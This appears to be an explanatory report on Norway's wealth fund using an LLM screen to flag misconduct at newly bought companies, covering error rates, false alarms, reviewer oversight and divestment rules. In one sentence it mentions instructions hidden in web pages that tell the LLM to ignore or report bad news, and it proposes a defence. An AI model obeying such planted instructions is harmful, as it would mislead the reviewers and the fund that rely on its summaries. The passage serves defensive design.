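The system clearly separated the researchers from the people under sanctions. But this is an easy test, since a search for someone under US sanctions will often return a page about the sanctions. The watchlist group is closer to what an investor needs to find, because regulators have warned about, fined or banned these people, often without much publicity. Their average score was below 0.18 with all three LLMs. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would probably have cleared most of them. Some may have done nothing very serious, and for others the relevant article may not have been in the top ten search results.

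Averaging may also have lowered their scores. The system scores each page separately, then averages the scores for each question. If one page out of ten scores 0.9 and the others score 0, the average is 0.09, about the same as for an ordinary politician. The LLM that gives the final verdict also receives the individual page scores, so it can correct for this, but it isn't required to. The food producer's case fits this pattern, with one or two damning articles among many harmless pages. A builder should therefore base the flag on the worst credible article instead of the average. A single mistaken article can then cause a false alarm, so the system depends more on its reviewers.

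Chernakov and colleagues' system gives old and new articles the same weight, which they list as a limitation. Ignoring old articles would be worse for a first-day check, which is partly meant to find overlooked stories. The system can keep an old story and show its age, so that the reviewer can ask whether the company has since dealt with the problem.

### Writing the summary and passing it on

NBIM says that the LLM provides "contextual summaries", and it does not give an example. For the food producer, a useful one might look like this:

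| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allegation | Cannery managers held the passports of about 60 workers from Myanmar, who had paid brokers four months' wages |
| Sources | Two articles in one provincial Thai newspaper, eight and seven months old, with links, saved copies and translations |
| Match to the company | Strong: the latest annual report lists the cannery's owner as a subsidiary, and the address is the same |
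| Company's response | The subsidiary says that the workers asked it to store the passports |
| Current status | Inspectors ordered the return of the passports; repayment of the fees unknown |
| Other coverage | None found in Thai, Burmese or English |
| Financial exposure | The cannery makes 30 percent of sales, mostly for export |

Requiring a link and a date for every claim makes the summary longer and the system slower, but it is worthwhile because LLMs sometimes write convincing but false statements. Chernakov and colleagues warn that their LLM may do so when it explains a score. Giving the LLM real articles to work from reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Anthropic tells its customers that Claude signals uncertainty instead of inventing results, but NBIM staff said in March 2026 that their tools still made errors.

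A link shows only that a page exists, so the summary should also quote the sentence that supports each claim, in the original language and in translation. A reviewer who reads Thai can then check it in a minute. The system should also save a copy of the page, because local newspapers delete articles, sometimes because companies persuade them to. Two articles that repeat the same claim shouldn't count as independent confirmation, and both articles here come from the same newspaper.

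NBIM receives the assessments once a day. Sending each flag as soon as it is ready would save a few hours, which matters little if the story behind it is eight months old. A daily batch is easier to staff, and an urgent case could still go out immediately.

The builder also has to decide whether reviewers see every new company or only the flagged ones. NBIM's wording suggests, but doesn't state, that it gets an assessment of every investment. A full list takes longer to read, but it helps reviewers notice when a search has failed. Chernakov and colleagues' system records the pages it can't read and leaves them out of the score. If the Thai newspaper's website had been down on Tuesday night, such a system would have given the food producer the same clean result as a company that nobody had ever accused. The daily assessment should therefore show which languages and sources the system searched,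 how many pages it read and how many it couldn't open.

On Wednesday morning, an analyst receives the summary about the food producer. The fund has owned the shares for less than a day, and the analyst now has an allegation from a single newspaper, a partial denial and an unanswered question about the fees.

### Mapping exposure to conflict areas

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) says that in 2025 it also developed an AI-assisted method that combines several data sources to find companies with a presence in war zones and other high-risk areas. There was public argument that year over the war in Gaza and the fund's investments in Israel.

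This screening starts from where a company operates, so it can pick out a company that nobody has accused of anything. NBIM uses the results to decide which companies to talk to and what to ask, and it held 25 meetings on the subject in 2025. NBIM says only that AI tools improve its ability to identify and assess the risks. An LLM could plausibly help by reading annual reports and lists of subsidiaries to find where a company has its factories, offices and customers. Anyone building an entry screen will already have much of this information, because they need the same list of subsidiaries and sites to match news stories to companies.

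## Checking the flags for false alarms and missed cases

The analyst who received the summary about the Thai food producer has to check whether the story is about this company, whether the newspaper printed it, whether it is still current, and whether somebody planted it. Companies without a flag need some checking too, because a search will also find nothing if a company has behaved badly but nobody dares to write about it.

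### How each fault shows

An analyst can usually spot a mix-up between two companies from details in the article. It may put the factory in a province where the company has none, or name a director who does not appear in the company's annual report. In the Thai case the match looks strong, but the analyst should still find out who owned the cannery at the time of the events. If the food producer bought it six months ago, an article from eight months ago describes the previous owner's conduct. The fund would still want to know what happened, but the story would be weaker evidence about the current management.

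An invented allegation is easy to spot if the summary has to quote its source, because the link won't work or the quoted sentence won't be on the page. Exaggeration is harder to spot, because the page exists and contains something similar. For instance, an LLM may write that police charged a manager when they only questioned him. The analyst should compare the verbs and numbers first, since a small change there can turn an inquiry into a conviction. Translation makes this worse. Thai verbs don't change with tense and nouns don't change in the plural, so a short sentence might mean that one manager keeps a worker's passport or that several managers used to keep many. An LLM has to choose one meaning in English, and a wrong choice reads as smoothly as the right one.

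Dates are sometimes wrong, partly because some news sites show the date of the last update, or today's date, next to an old article. A detail in the text, such as the name of a minister who has since left office, can reveal the article's real age. The summary may also leave out how the case ended. If the system had found only the first Thai article, it would have reported that the managers were holding the passports, but not that labour inspectors ordered the managers to return them a month later. The analyst should look for later articles and for court or inspection records. An old case can still be a valid warning, because the company may still use the same labour brokers.

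A rival, a dismissed manager or a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) may feed a false story to a newspaper. Warning signs include several small outlets printing nearly the same text within a day or two, no named witness or document, and publication just before a share sale or contract award. The best check is evidence the accuser couldn't have produced, such as the inspectors' order in the Thai case. But an accuser with a motive can still be right. Wirecard, a German payments company, spent years blaming short sellers for reports of fraud in its accounts, then collapsed in 2020 when 1.9 billion euros turned out to be missing.

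Someone could also try to mislead the LLM directly by hiding instructions on a web page to ignore bad news or to report some. A person looking at the page might not see them, so the system should save the exact text the LLM received as well as a picture of the page.

Missing news coverage is the hardest fault to notice because the analyst has no article to open. If a company with 10,000 workers has hundreds of articles about its profits and charity work but none about an accident, a strike or a lawsuit, local journalists may be avoiding those subjects. Another sign is a search result that leads to a deleted page. State censorship is one cause, but newspapers may also fear losing an advertiser or being sued. Defamation is a crime in Thailand, so a provincial newspaper there has a reason to be careful when it reports on a large employer.

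For such companies, the system needs sources that the local authorities don't control, such as journalists in exile, foreign trade unions, and court and customs records in the countries that buy the company's goods. If these contain nothing either, the system should report that it found too little to judge, rather than give a low risk rating that would mislead the reviewer.

### How often LLMs get facts wrong

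Without error rates from NBIM, outside tests are the best available guide. Some of the most recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*, asks factual questions on subjects such as business, law and health. The model may decline to answer, and it loses points for a wrong guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" like this:

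hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50 percent means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

The differences between models are large. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in October 2026 was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firm's other published scores allow a rough estimate of what three of these rates mean for 100 questions:

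| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Claude Opus 5.5 got the most questions right of the three, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. The more cautious model may be better for a screen with human reviewers, because they can spot a blank field but not a confident wrong answer.

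A newer model doesn't always guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was nine points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Two months earlier, the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A fund that changes its model could therefore get a screen that guesses much more or much less than before, and it would not know which without testing.

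These rates don't estimate how many of NBIM's flags are wrong, because the benchmark tests what a model can recall, while the entry screen searches for articles and gives them to the LLM to read. A model that guesses at obscure facts from memory may still accurately summarise an article it is given.

The benchmark is more relevant where the search leaves a gap. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that web search can help, but that models need to know what to search for. If an LLM wrongly recalls that the cannery belongs to another group, it will search for the wrong names. If neither article mentions whether anyone repaid the workers' fees, a model that tends to guess is presumably more likely to fill in an answer than to write "unknown".

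Tests of AI assistants on news are closer to the reviewer's problem. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found that assistants misrepresented news content in 45 percent of the cases it evaluated, and that the problem appeared across languages and regions, according to the data site Voronoi. The 2025 tests used models that developers have since replaced, and "misrepresented" can cover anything from a misleading emphasis to an invented event. The error rate for a careful screen in late 2026 is therefore probably lower. But the result shows that giving a model access to real news doesn't make its account of the news reliable.

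An LLM could also score well on average but do poorly in less common languages. LLMs learn from far more English text than Burmese or Khmer, and a reviewer who reads only the English summary is less likely to notice a mistake in those languages. A builder can measure this by giving the LLM 50 local articles in each important language and having a bilingual analyst check every claim in the summaries against the originals.

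A summary of misconduct should get no credit if it contains an invented material fact, even if it meets every other requirement. Artificial Analysis applies this rule in its test of legal work. A summary with six correct facts and one invented criminal charge should fail, because the charge would make the fund sell.

### Why a good screen still raises many false alarms

Suppose that 1,000 companies enter the portfolio and that 40 of them have a serious problem. The screen catches 36 of the 40. It also wrongly flags some of the other 960, and the result depends heavily on how many:

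| | 5% of sound companies flagged | 1% of sound companies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 36 | 36 |
| False alarms | 48 | About 10 |
| All flags | 84 | About 46 |
| Precision | 43% | 79% |
| Missed cases | 4 | 4 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, so in the first column it is 36 ÷ (36 + 48), or 43 percent. More than half of the flags are wrong even though the screen catches nine out of ten bad companies and clears 95 percent of the good ones. Good companies outnumber bad ones by 24 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Catching all 40 bad companies would raise precision only to 45 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would raise it to 79 percent.

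Precision depends just as much on the share of bad companies. The 4 percent in the example is an assumption, but it matches the share of index newcomers that NBIM sold or stayed out of in 2025. The entry screen comes after NBIM's check of newcomers, which should already have removed some of the worst companies. If 10 of the 1,000 companies had a serious problem and the screen caught nine, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alarms, and precision would be 15 percent. Precision could be higher for shares that external managers buy outside the index, because NBIM may not have checked those companies beforehand.

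If each flag takes two hours to review, as assumed earlier for the cost of the screen, 84 flags would take 168 hours, including 96 hours on false alarms. At the lower false-alarm rate, the total would be about 91 hours. Either workload is manageable over a year, but a quarterly batch of 100 index newcomers would produce about eight flags and 17 hours of work, which would take two or three analysts to clear in a day. Two hours may also be too little for a case like the cannery, where somebody has to read Thai and perhaps call the labour inspectorate.

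Selling every flagged company would avoid this work but would be a bad policy. At the higher false-alarm rate, the fund would sell its stakes in 84 companies, 48 of them wrongly flagged. If each stake were worth $4.5 million, like the one in the food producer, the fund would sell $216 million of shares in sound companies. It would also pay trading costs and miss any gains on those shares.

The 24-hour deadline applies only to the flag, so the time a reviewer can take depends on how soon other investors will learn of the problem. The Thai story has been online for eight months, so another three days of checking would probably cost the fund little. If prosecutors searched a company's head office this morning, the share price could fall by the afternoon. But a search is much easier to confirm, so the reviewer may not need long.

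### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Review removes false alarms, but it can also remove correct flags. Suppose that reviewers reject 80 percent of the 48 false alarms and, by mistake, 10 percent of the 36 correct flags. That leaves about 10 false alarms and 32 correct flags, so precision rises from 43 to 77 percent. However, the number of bad companies missed also rises, from four to about eight. A fund that counts only the false alarms its reviewers remove will overestimate how well the reviewers are doing.

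It is uncertain how many errors real reviewers would catch. Psychologists have found that both beginners and experts, such as pilots and doctors, tend to accept a computer's suggestions, which they call "automation bias". A fluent summary with links could easily have this effect on an analyst who is short of time and has more flags to review.

AI also fabricates information outside the laboratory. By June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). (The 4.2 percent in that title doesn't match the 11 percent that Artificial Analysis itself published for the model, but the court cases are a separate count.) In one case, the court ordered attorneys to pay more than $110,000 in sanctions for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated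 quotations.

A lawyer can usually check whether a case exists in a few minutes and has strong reasons to do so, yet hundreds of filings still contained invented material. The tracker can't show how often lawyers miss such errors, because it doesn't count the filings where someone caught the error in time. Some of the increase must come from more lawyers using AI. Still, these filings show that a qualified person in the process won't necessarily check anything.

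If the analyst reads the original article, or a plain translation of it, before the LLM's summary, she can form her own view of how serious the problem is. A second analyst can then review any flag that might lead to a sale, as well as a sample of the flags the first analyst rejected.

A fund can also test its reviewers by mixing in flags that it knows to be false. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. A manager at the fund could change one fact in a summary, such as the name of the subsidiary or the outcome of a court case, and record how often analysts catch the error. The manager would have to withdraw each false flag before anyone could trade on it.

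NBIM could show how thorough its review is by publishing how often reviewers reject flags. At the example's rates, between a fifth and more than half of the flags would be false alarms. If reviewers rejected almost none, either the screen would be much more accurate than the one in the example or the reviewers would be approving false alarms.

The rejection rate will matter more if NBIM gives its AI tools more freedom. Stian Kirkeberg, its head of machine learning and AI, told Reuters that "at some stage" NBIM would trust an agent to make some decisions and just monitor it, according to Cyprus Mail. He said that NBIM was not doing this yet and that human oversight would remain essential. A record of which flags people rejected, and why, would help NBIM judge which decisions an agent could safely make.

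### Finding out what the screen missed

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because nobody reviews the companies that the system hasn't flagged. Checking a random sample of unflagged companies by hand works poorly when misses are rare. In the example with 84 flags, four bad companies remain among 916 unflagged ones. A sample of 100 would have about a 63 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the fund might wrongly conclude that the screen misses nothing. It would be better to concentrate the sample where misses are more likely, such as in countries with censored media or among companies about which the system found very few pages.

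Another method is to run the screen on companies with known scandals, using only articles from before each scandal became widely known. The scandals have to be recent, because an LLM that learned about one in training could flag the company from memory and make the search look better than it is. The test also needs many cases. If the screen caught 36 out of 40, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 96 percent, a wide range for a fund deciding how much to rely on it.

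The fund can also find missed cases by comparing its screening results with later reports. Whenever a data vendor, a newspaper or the Council on Ethics reports a problem at a company that the screen had cleared, the fund should check whether the evidence was available on the first day. If it was, the fund should then find out whether the search missed it, the LLM misread it or the reviewer dismissed it, because each failure needs a different fix.

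A screen with wide coverage can still miss many cases. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Tangen (2026) told Norway's parliament in May that the fund could now monitor all its companies "in most of the world's languages, at any time", but he gave no figures for how many problems the monitoring finds or misses. A system may read Burmese but use the wrong search terms, or find the right article but rate it unimportant.

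### The Bet Shemesh Engines case

The fund's best-known recent miss became public in August 2025, when the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten reported on the fund's stake in Bet Shemesh Engines, an Israeli jet engine company. Its services to Israel's armed forces included maintaining fighter jets, according to Daily Sabah's *Norway orders review of its wealth fund's Israel investments*. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre called the investment worrying, and the government ordered a review on 5 August.

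The fund first bought the shares in November 2023, about a month after the war in Gaza began. An external manager bought them, and NBIM declined to give details of the manager, according to The National's *Norway's sovereign fund expects more withdrawals from Israeli portfolio* (2025). The stake was worth $3.6 million at the end of 2023 and $15 million, or 2.09 percent of the company, at the end of 2024, according to The New Arab's *Norway wealth fund acknowledges failings over Israeli investment*. The fund increased its stake again in 2025, as Nicolai Tangen confirmed in IPE's *Norway orders review of SWF's Israel investments*.

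NBIM deployed the AI entry screen in 2025, after the fund had first bought the company. The screen wouldn't have covered the later purchases either, because the company was no longer new to the portfolio. The case is therefore not evidence that the screen fails, but it does show how a company can become a bigger problem after the fund first buys it, as the stake grows or a war continues.

An earlier safeguard had the same limit. From 2024, NBIM required external managers to get approval before buying shares in Israeli companies that were not already in the portfolio, and it refused some requests, according to Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global* (2025), a letter to the finance ministry about the case. The rule didn't apply to Bet Shemesh because it was already in the portfolio.

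NBIM had a later chance to catch the problem. In 2024, it began reviewing its Israeli companies individually, using several sources, including lists of companies compiled by various organisations. It rated each company low, medium or high risk. In May 2025, reviewers rated Bet Shemesh medium. The National reported that the rating was high, but Norges Bank wrote that it was medium and would have been high given the information that emerged afterwards.

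The difference between medium and high mattered a great deal, because NBIM had either sold every company it rated high or the Council on Ethics had assessed it. Tangen acknowledged that Bet Shemesh should have been rated high and that NBIM should have told the Council or sold the shares itself, according to European Pensions' *NBIM divests from 11 Israeli companies*. (The Council could still recommend ethical exclusions at the time.)

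It is unclear whether the reviewers lacked the information or misjudged it. According to The New Arab, Tangen told the broadcaster NRK that Bet Shemesh hadn't been on any list recommending divestment. This suggests that the reviewers relied too much on such lists. A company that makes and services jet engines in a country at war deserves a closer look even if no organisation has listed it. NBIM also held quarterly meetings with Bet Shemesh, but the war in Gaza did not come up as a theme, according to The National.

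An LLM searching the company's own publications and the Hebrew press might well have found its military contracts, and a routine question about the armed forces would have brought them to the reviewers' attention. But if the reviewers already knew about the contracts and still considered the risk medium, a better search would not have changed their assessment. NBIM has not said whether they used AI tools in the May review. In its August letter, Norges Bank wrote only that NBIM had "recently" expanded its use of AI in risk assessments and was monitoring new companies in the portfolio daily. The entry screen may have been running by then, but the letter doesn't link the daily monitoring to LLMs.

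One publicised miss also can't show how often NBIM's reviews fail. Between the start of 2024 and the summer of 2025, NBIM sold its shares in 10 smaller Israeli companies, and few people outside the fund heard about the sales. In August it ended its external managers' Israeli mandates and sold its shares in the 11 Israeli companies it held outside the benchmark index, including Bet Shemesh. It also re-reviewed its remaining Israeli companies and sent the Council on Ethics information about several of them, so the May review may have underrated the risk at other companies too.

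The miss embarrassed the fund, but it did not lose money on the shares. They were worth 390 million kroner and had gained 215 million in 2025 alone, according to Brussels Signal's *Norway to review sovereign wealth fund's Israeli investments* (2025). If a screen had flagged Bet Shemesh in January and NBIM had sold the shares, the fund would have avoided the scandal but given up most of that gain. The company would therefore count as a missed case if the screen were tested on finding serious ethical problems, even though a January sale would have counted as a mistake in a test of avoiding financial losses.

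## Deciding whether to sell, stay and talk, or exclude

Suppose the analyst confirms the story about the Thai food producer. The cannery's managers held the workers' passports and returned them only after the inspection, and nobody has repaid the brokers' fees. The fund still owns $4.5 million of the producer's shares.

Before deciding what to do with the shares it already holds, NBIM can stop buying more. This costs almost nothing and can keep the holding smaller, because investors often build up a stake over several days. NBIM should also call the external manager who picked the company, since the manager may already know about the risk and have a reason for buying anyway. NBIM can then keep the shares, talk to the company or sell. Until November 2025, a serious case could also lead to exclusion on ethical grounds.

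| Course | Who decides | Ground | Does the public learn the name? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and monitor | NBIM | The risk is acceptable | No | Yes, at any time |
| Dialogue | NBIM, or Norges Bank's Executive Board in ethical cases | Financial risk or the ethical guidelines | Sometimes, mainly in ethical cases | Yes |
| Risk-based divestment | NBIM | Financial risk | No, only the topic and the number of companies | Yes, by NBIM |
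| Ethical exclusion (new ones suspended since November 2025) | The Executive Board, usually on the Council on Ethics' advice | Unacceptable risk of serious ethical breaches | Yes, with the reasons | Yes, by the Executive Board |

### What speaks for each course

Holding makes sense if the company has fixed the problem, or if the share price is already low enough to make up for it. A shareholder can also put pressure on the company by voting. In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management voted against at least one director at 35 companies with heightened sustainability risk, 28 of them over environmental failures and seven over social ones. The manager may also consider legal action where a company's alleged conduct threatens market integrity. Legal action would be more useful after an accounting fraud, where the shareholders are victims, than in a case like the cannery.

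A dialogue could get the workers their money back, but NBIM would probably not start one. It chooses dialogues by how much the topic matters financially, how severe the risk is and how large the fund's investment is. An investment of $4.5 million is tiny for this fund. In 2025 it met 1,341 companies, fewer than a fifth of those it owned. Human rights came up in 84 meetings and corruption in 15.

NBIM's best evidence that talking works concerns climate policy. It studied 59 companies it had approached about net zero targets and found that 17 percent had set science-based targets, a higher share than among similar companies it had not approached. But NBIM may have picked companies that were more willing to listen, and setting a target is easier than paying back workers. Talks can also take many years. In 2013 the finance ministry asked Norges Bank to talk to Eni and Shell about oil spills in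 the Niger Delta. Norges Bank ended its dialogue with Shell only in 2025, after Shell had sold its onshore business in Nigeria.

The financial case for selling depends on what other investors already know. Suppose the analyst estimates a 20 percent chance that the United States will block the cannery's exports, and expects the shares to fall by 35 percent if it does. The expected loss is 7 percent of the stake, or $315,000. If selling costs 2 percent, or $90,000, the fund should sell. Even if dialogue with the company halved the chance of a ban, the expected loss would be $157,500, still more than the cost of selling.

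But this calculation assumes that the share price doesn't yet reflect the risk. The article has been online for eight months, and the investors who set the price of a small Thai company mostly read Thai. If they have already lowered the price to account for the risk, the fund bought at a fair price, and selling would simply cost it $90,000. So an analyst should check how the price moved after the article came out and whether local brokers have written about the cannery.

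Selling a stake in a small company can also take months, even if a flag within 24 hours lets the fund start early. If $300,000 of the producer's shares change hands on a normal day, and NBIM limits itself to a fifth of that to avoid pushing the price down, selling its stake would take 75 trading days, or more than three months. NBIM could sell faster by finding a buyer for the whole stake, probably at a discount.

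Ethical exclusion, by contrast, did not depend on the effect on returns. The Council on Ethics assessed a company against the guidelines and recommended exclusion or observation (a public warning that the company might be excluded later), and the Executive Board decided. The Board could also try dialogue first. In 2024 it chose a dialogue of up to two years with the French companies Bolloré and Compagnie de l'Odet about sexual violence, harassment and labour rights abuses. In 2025, after attempts at engagement, it excluded both, as the Council had recommended the year before.

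### When it is lawful to trade on a flag

Selling because of the Thai article is generally lawful, even if almost no foreign investors have read it. Insider trading laws forbid trading on important information that is not public, and a newspaper article is public. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Norway also applies, defines inside information as precise information about a company or its shares that is not yet public and would probably move the price significantly if published. Its preamble adds that research based on public data is not in itself inside information.

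Guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and phones a broker to sell the owner's shares. The passenger is using public information because anyone could have seen the fire. Under the same guidance, information can be public even if it is available only abroad, or if only someone with unusual resources or expertise could have worked it out. Information that an LLM finds by searching provincial newspapers in dozens of languages fits this description well. But the rules vary between countries. American law, for example, depends heavily on whether someone broke a duty by using the information or passing it on. The producer's shares trade in Thailand, so NBIM would have to follow Thai law too.

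The fund is more likely to break the law through its follow-up calls than through the search. If an analyst phones the labour inspectorate and an official accidentally reveals that prosecutors will charge the company next week, the fund probably has inside information and could not legally sell until the news is public. The same could happen in a dialogue with the company if a manager mentions that its largest export customer is about to leave. Talking first may therefore prevent an investor from selling when it most wants to.

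An AI agent that browses the web might open a stolen document or a page that a company put online by mistake. The system should record where each fact came from and send doubtful material to a lawyer before anyone who can trade sees it.

### How tracking error limits sales

A risk-based divestment is an investment decision, so it must stay within the limit on tracking error. If the company is in the benchmark index, selling it makes the fund's return differ from the index's whenever the stock does better or worse than the market. The effect of selling one company is roughly its weight in the fund multiplied by how far its return usually strays from the index's in a year.

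For most companies, selling has a negligible effect on the fund's tracking error. An average holding is about 0.01 percent of the fund. If its return typically strays 30 percentage points from the index, selling it adds 0.003 points of tracking error. The effects of many unrelated sales partly cancel out, so selling 58 such companies would produce about 0.02 points on its own, but would raise the fund's total only from 0.37 to about 0.371, against a ceiling of 1.25. If the food producer is not in the index, selling it reduces tracking error because it brings the fund closer to the index.

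Selling a very large company, one that makes up 3 percent of the fund and whose return typically differs from the index's by 20 points, would raise the total to about 0.7. Selling four such companies would exceed the ceiling, and fewer might be enough if they were all technology companies whose shares rise and fall together. NBIM can therefore sell small companies on an analyst's suspicion, but it has to be much more selective about selling the largest ones.

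An ethical exclusion doesn't use up this allowance, because the excluded company also leaves the benchmark index. If its shares later double, the fund misses the gain, but NBIM's result against the index is unaffected. After a risk-based divestment, the company stays in the index, so NBIM's result against the index suffers if the shares rise. This gives NBIM a reason to check carefully whether a flag is financially important. It also makes risk-based divestment a poor tool for dealing with abuse that is serious but profitable.

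### What NBIM decided in 2025

In 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) sold or stayed out of 58 companies and began or continued dialogues with another 73. It also reports 66 risk-based dialogues but doesn't explain the difference, which may arise because one dialogue can involve several companies. NBIM reversed 14 earlier divestments, including those of healthcare operators, paper manufacturers and professional services firms. Its original reasons for those sales included patient abuse, aggressive tax avoidance and poor treatment of workers.

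NBIM sorts these decisions by topic and by the reason for the risk:

| Topic | Reason NBIM recorded | Sold or not bought | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Exposure to risky markets | 19 | 2 |
| Biodiversity and ecosystems | Exposure to risky markets | 5 | 1 |
| Human capital | Exposure to risky markets | 4 | 1 |
| Corruption | Exposure to risky markets | 2 | 1 |
| Children's rights | Exposure to risky markets | 2 | 0 |
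| Consumer interests | The company's poor risk management | 5 | 1 |
| Water management | The company's poor risk management | 1 | 0 |
| Climate change | High greenhouse gas emissions | 5 | 3 |
| Tax | Aggressive tax planning | 0 | 4 |
| Other | Other significant sustainability risks | 15 | 1 |

NBIM put 32 of the 58 decisions in its category for exposure to risky markets. Only six are in categories for poor risk management at the company, five about consumers and one about water. NBIM has four other categories for poor risk management, covering human rights, corruption, human capital and children's rights, but none contained any decisions in 2025.

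This is odd if AI flags led to many of the sales. A flag about forced labour at a particular factory is evidence about that company, so one would expect the resulting sale to be listed under poor management of human rights risks, but no sales are listed there. The 19 human rights decisions look more like the result of NBIM's studies of markets and sectors.

However, the table does not contradict NBIM's claim that it sold flagged companies early. NBIM may use "exposure to markets" for any company that operates in a risky country, including one with a documented scandal. It may have counted fraud cases among the 15 under "other", since no category specifically covers accounting fraud. Or, as with the monitoring processes, it may have left out ordinary sales by portfolio managers. An outsider can conclude only that the published categories do not support the claim on forced labour or corruption.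 A column showing how NBIM first learned of each problem would settle the question without naming any company.

NBIM has made 633 risk-based divestment decisions since 2012 and reversed 39, or about 6 percent. Most companies stay out for years. Some never improve, and others leave the index, which removes the main reason to look at them again. If the fund sells a company over a false allegation, it may not correct the mistake for a long time, particularly if the company is small and nobody writes about it afterwards. A builder could schedule a second review of every company it sells after a flag.

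### The suspension of new exclusions

In 2025, before the rules changed, Norges Bank announced 10 exclusions and put three companies under observation. It also reversed one exclusion and ended one observation.

In early November 2025, Norway's parliament voted to pause ethical divestment while the government rewrote the guidelines. The rules changed because the fund might have had to sell some of its largest holdings, such as Microsoft and Amazon, over their links with Israel's war in Gaza. The Labour government needed votes from the conservative opposition to pass the measure, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025). IPE reported that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg had argued in October that Norway faced its most serious security situation since the Second World War.

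The finance ministry then issued the *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global*, which apply until a new framework is in place. Norges Bank may not exclude companies or put them under observation, but it may reverse its earlier decisions, so the list of excluded companies can only get shorter. The Council on Ethics still monitors the fund's investments. The guidelines keep many ethical criteria, including serious or systematic human rights violations, but the Council now uses these criteria to identify companies for "potential ownership activities". It could still investigate the cannery and tell Norges Bank what it found, but it could not recommend excluding the producer.

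The ministry also asked for closer checks where conditions in a country could change quickly, such as in an armed conflict, according to the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*. Responsible Investor reported in *NBIM 'must do enhanced due diligence' during ethical framework suspension* that the request followed criticism from the UN's business and human rights body.

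While exclusions are suspended, NBIM can still sell on financial grounds, so risk-based divestment has become more important. If the entry screen finds forced labour at a new company, NBIM can sell quietly, but Norges Bank can't publicly exclude the company. The suspension may also push some ethical cases into the financial process, where NBIM has to show that the abuse could hurt returns.

### The committee's proposals

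In November 2025 the government asked an expert committee to review the fund's ethical rules and some of its other responsible investment work. Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, chaired the committee. It delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026, according to Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026).

The committee would let Norges Bank choose what to do about a company. The Council on Ethics would remain independent and keep assessing the risk of serious ethical breaches, but would no longer recommend what action to take. Norges Bank would generally try to influence the company as an owner first, and could exclude it if that failed. Norges Bank should also rehearse what it would do if a conflict turned into war, and keep publishing the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them, NHH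 reported.

Financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, according to *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026). The committee reasons that extensive exclusions could limit the fund's choice of investments and weaken its long-term return. Excluding the largest companies would matter most, since leaving out a food producer worth $300 million has almost no effect on the return.

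The main proposals that NHH and Tveitdal describe do not concern AI, but they would affect the most serious flags. The rule about trying to influence companies first applies where the Council has found an ethical risk, while the entry screen is meant to help NBIM act within days on a financial risk. If the Council and NBIM are both looking at the same company, the new framework would have to settle whether NBIM may sell before the dialogue begins. Selling first would protect the fund's money but end its influence as an owner.

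The proposals are not yet rules. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go out for consultation before the government made its own proposal, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). Most of the early argument was about a different proposal, to let the fund invest in some nuclear weapons producers. The Conservatives called the report a good starting point, and the Progress Party welcomed giving the fund more say over its investments. The leader of the Socialist Left Party, whose support the government needs for its budget, said the controversy showed that pausing the Council's work had been a mistake.

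### The dispute over quiet sales

When NBIM sells the food producer, another investor buys the shares, and the company neither gains nor loses any money. The workers still owe the brokers, and the new shareholder may never ask about the debt. Ødegaard, a finance researcher at the University of Stavanger, argued in a talk about exclusion that an investor who is not an owner is irrelevant to the company (Ødegaard (2025), in *Ansvarlig forvaltning*). This also applies to a quiet sale, which lacks the publicity that makes an exclusion uncomfortable for the company.

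International standards reflect the same concern. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, a business should use whatever influence it has over a company that causes harm, and try to increase that influence if it is too weak. It should also consider whether leaving would itself hurt people. The OECD guidelines treat leaving as a last resort. The danger is greater when a customer leaves than when a shareholder does. If foreign supermarkets drop the cannery, 60 indebted workers may lose their jobs, but they probably wouldn't lose a day's work if the fund sold its shares. They would, however, lose a shareholder that knew about the fees and could have asked the company to repay them.

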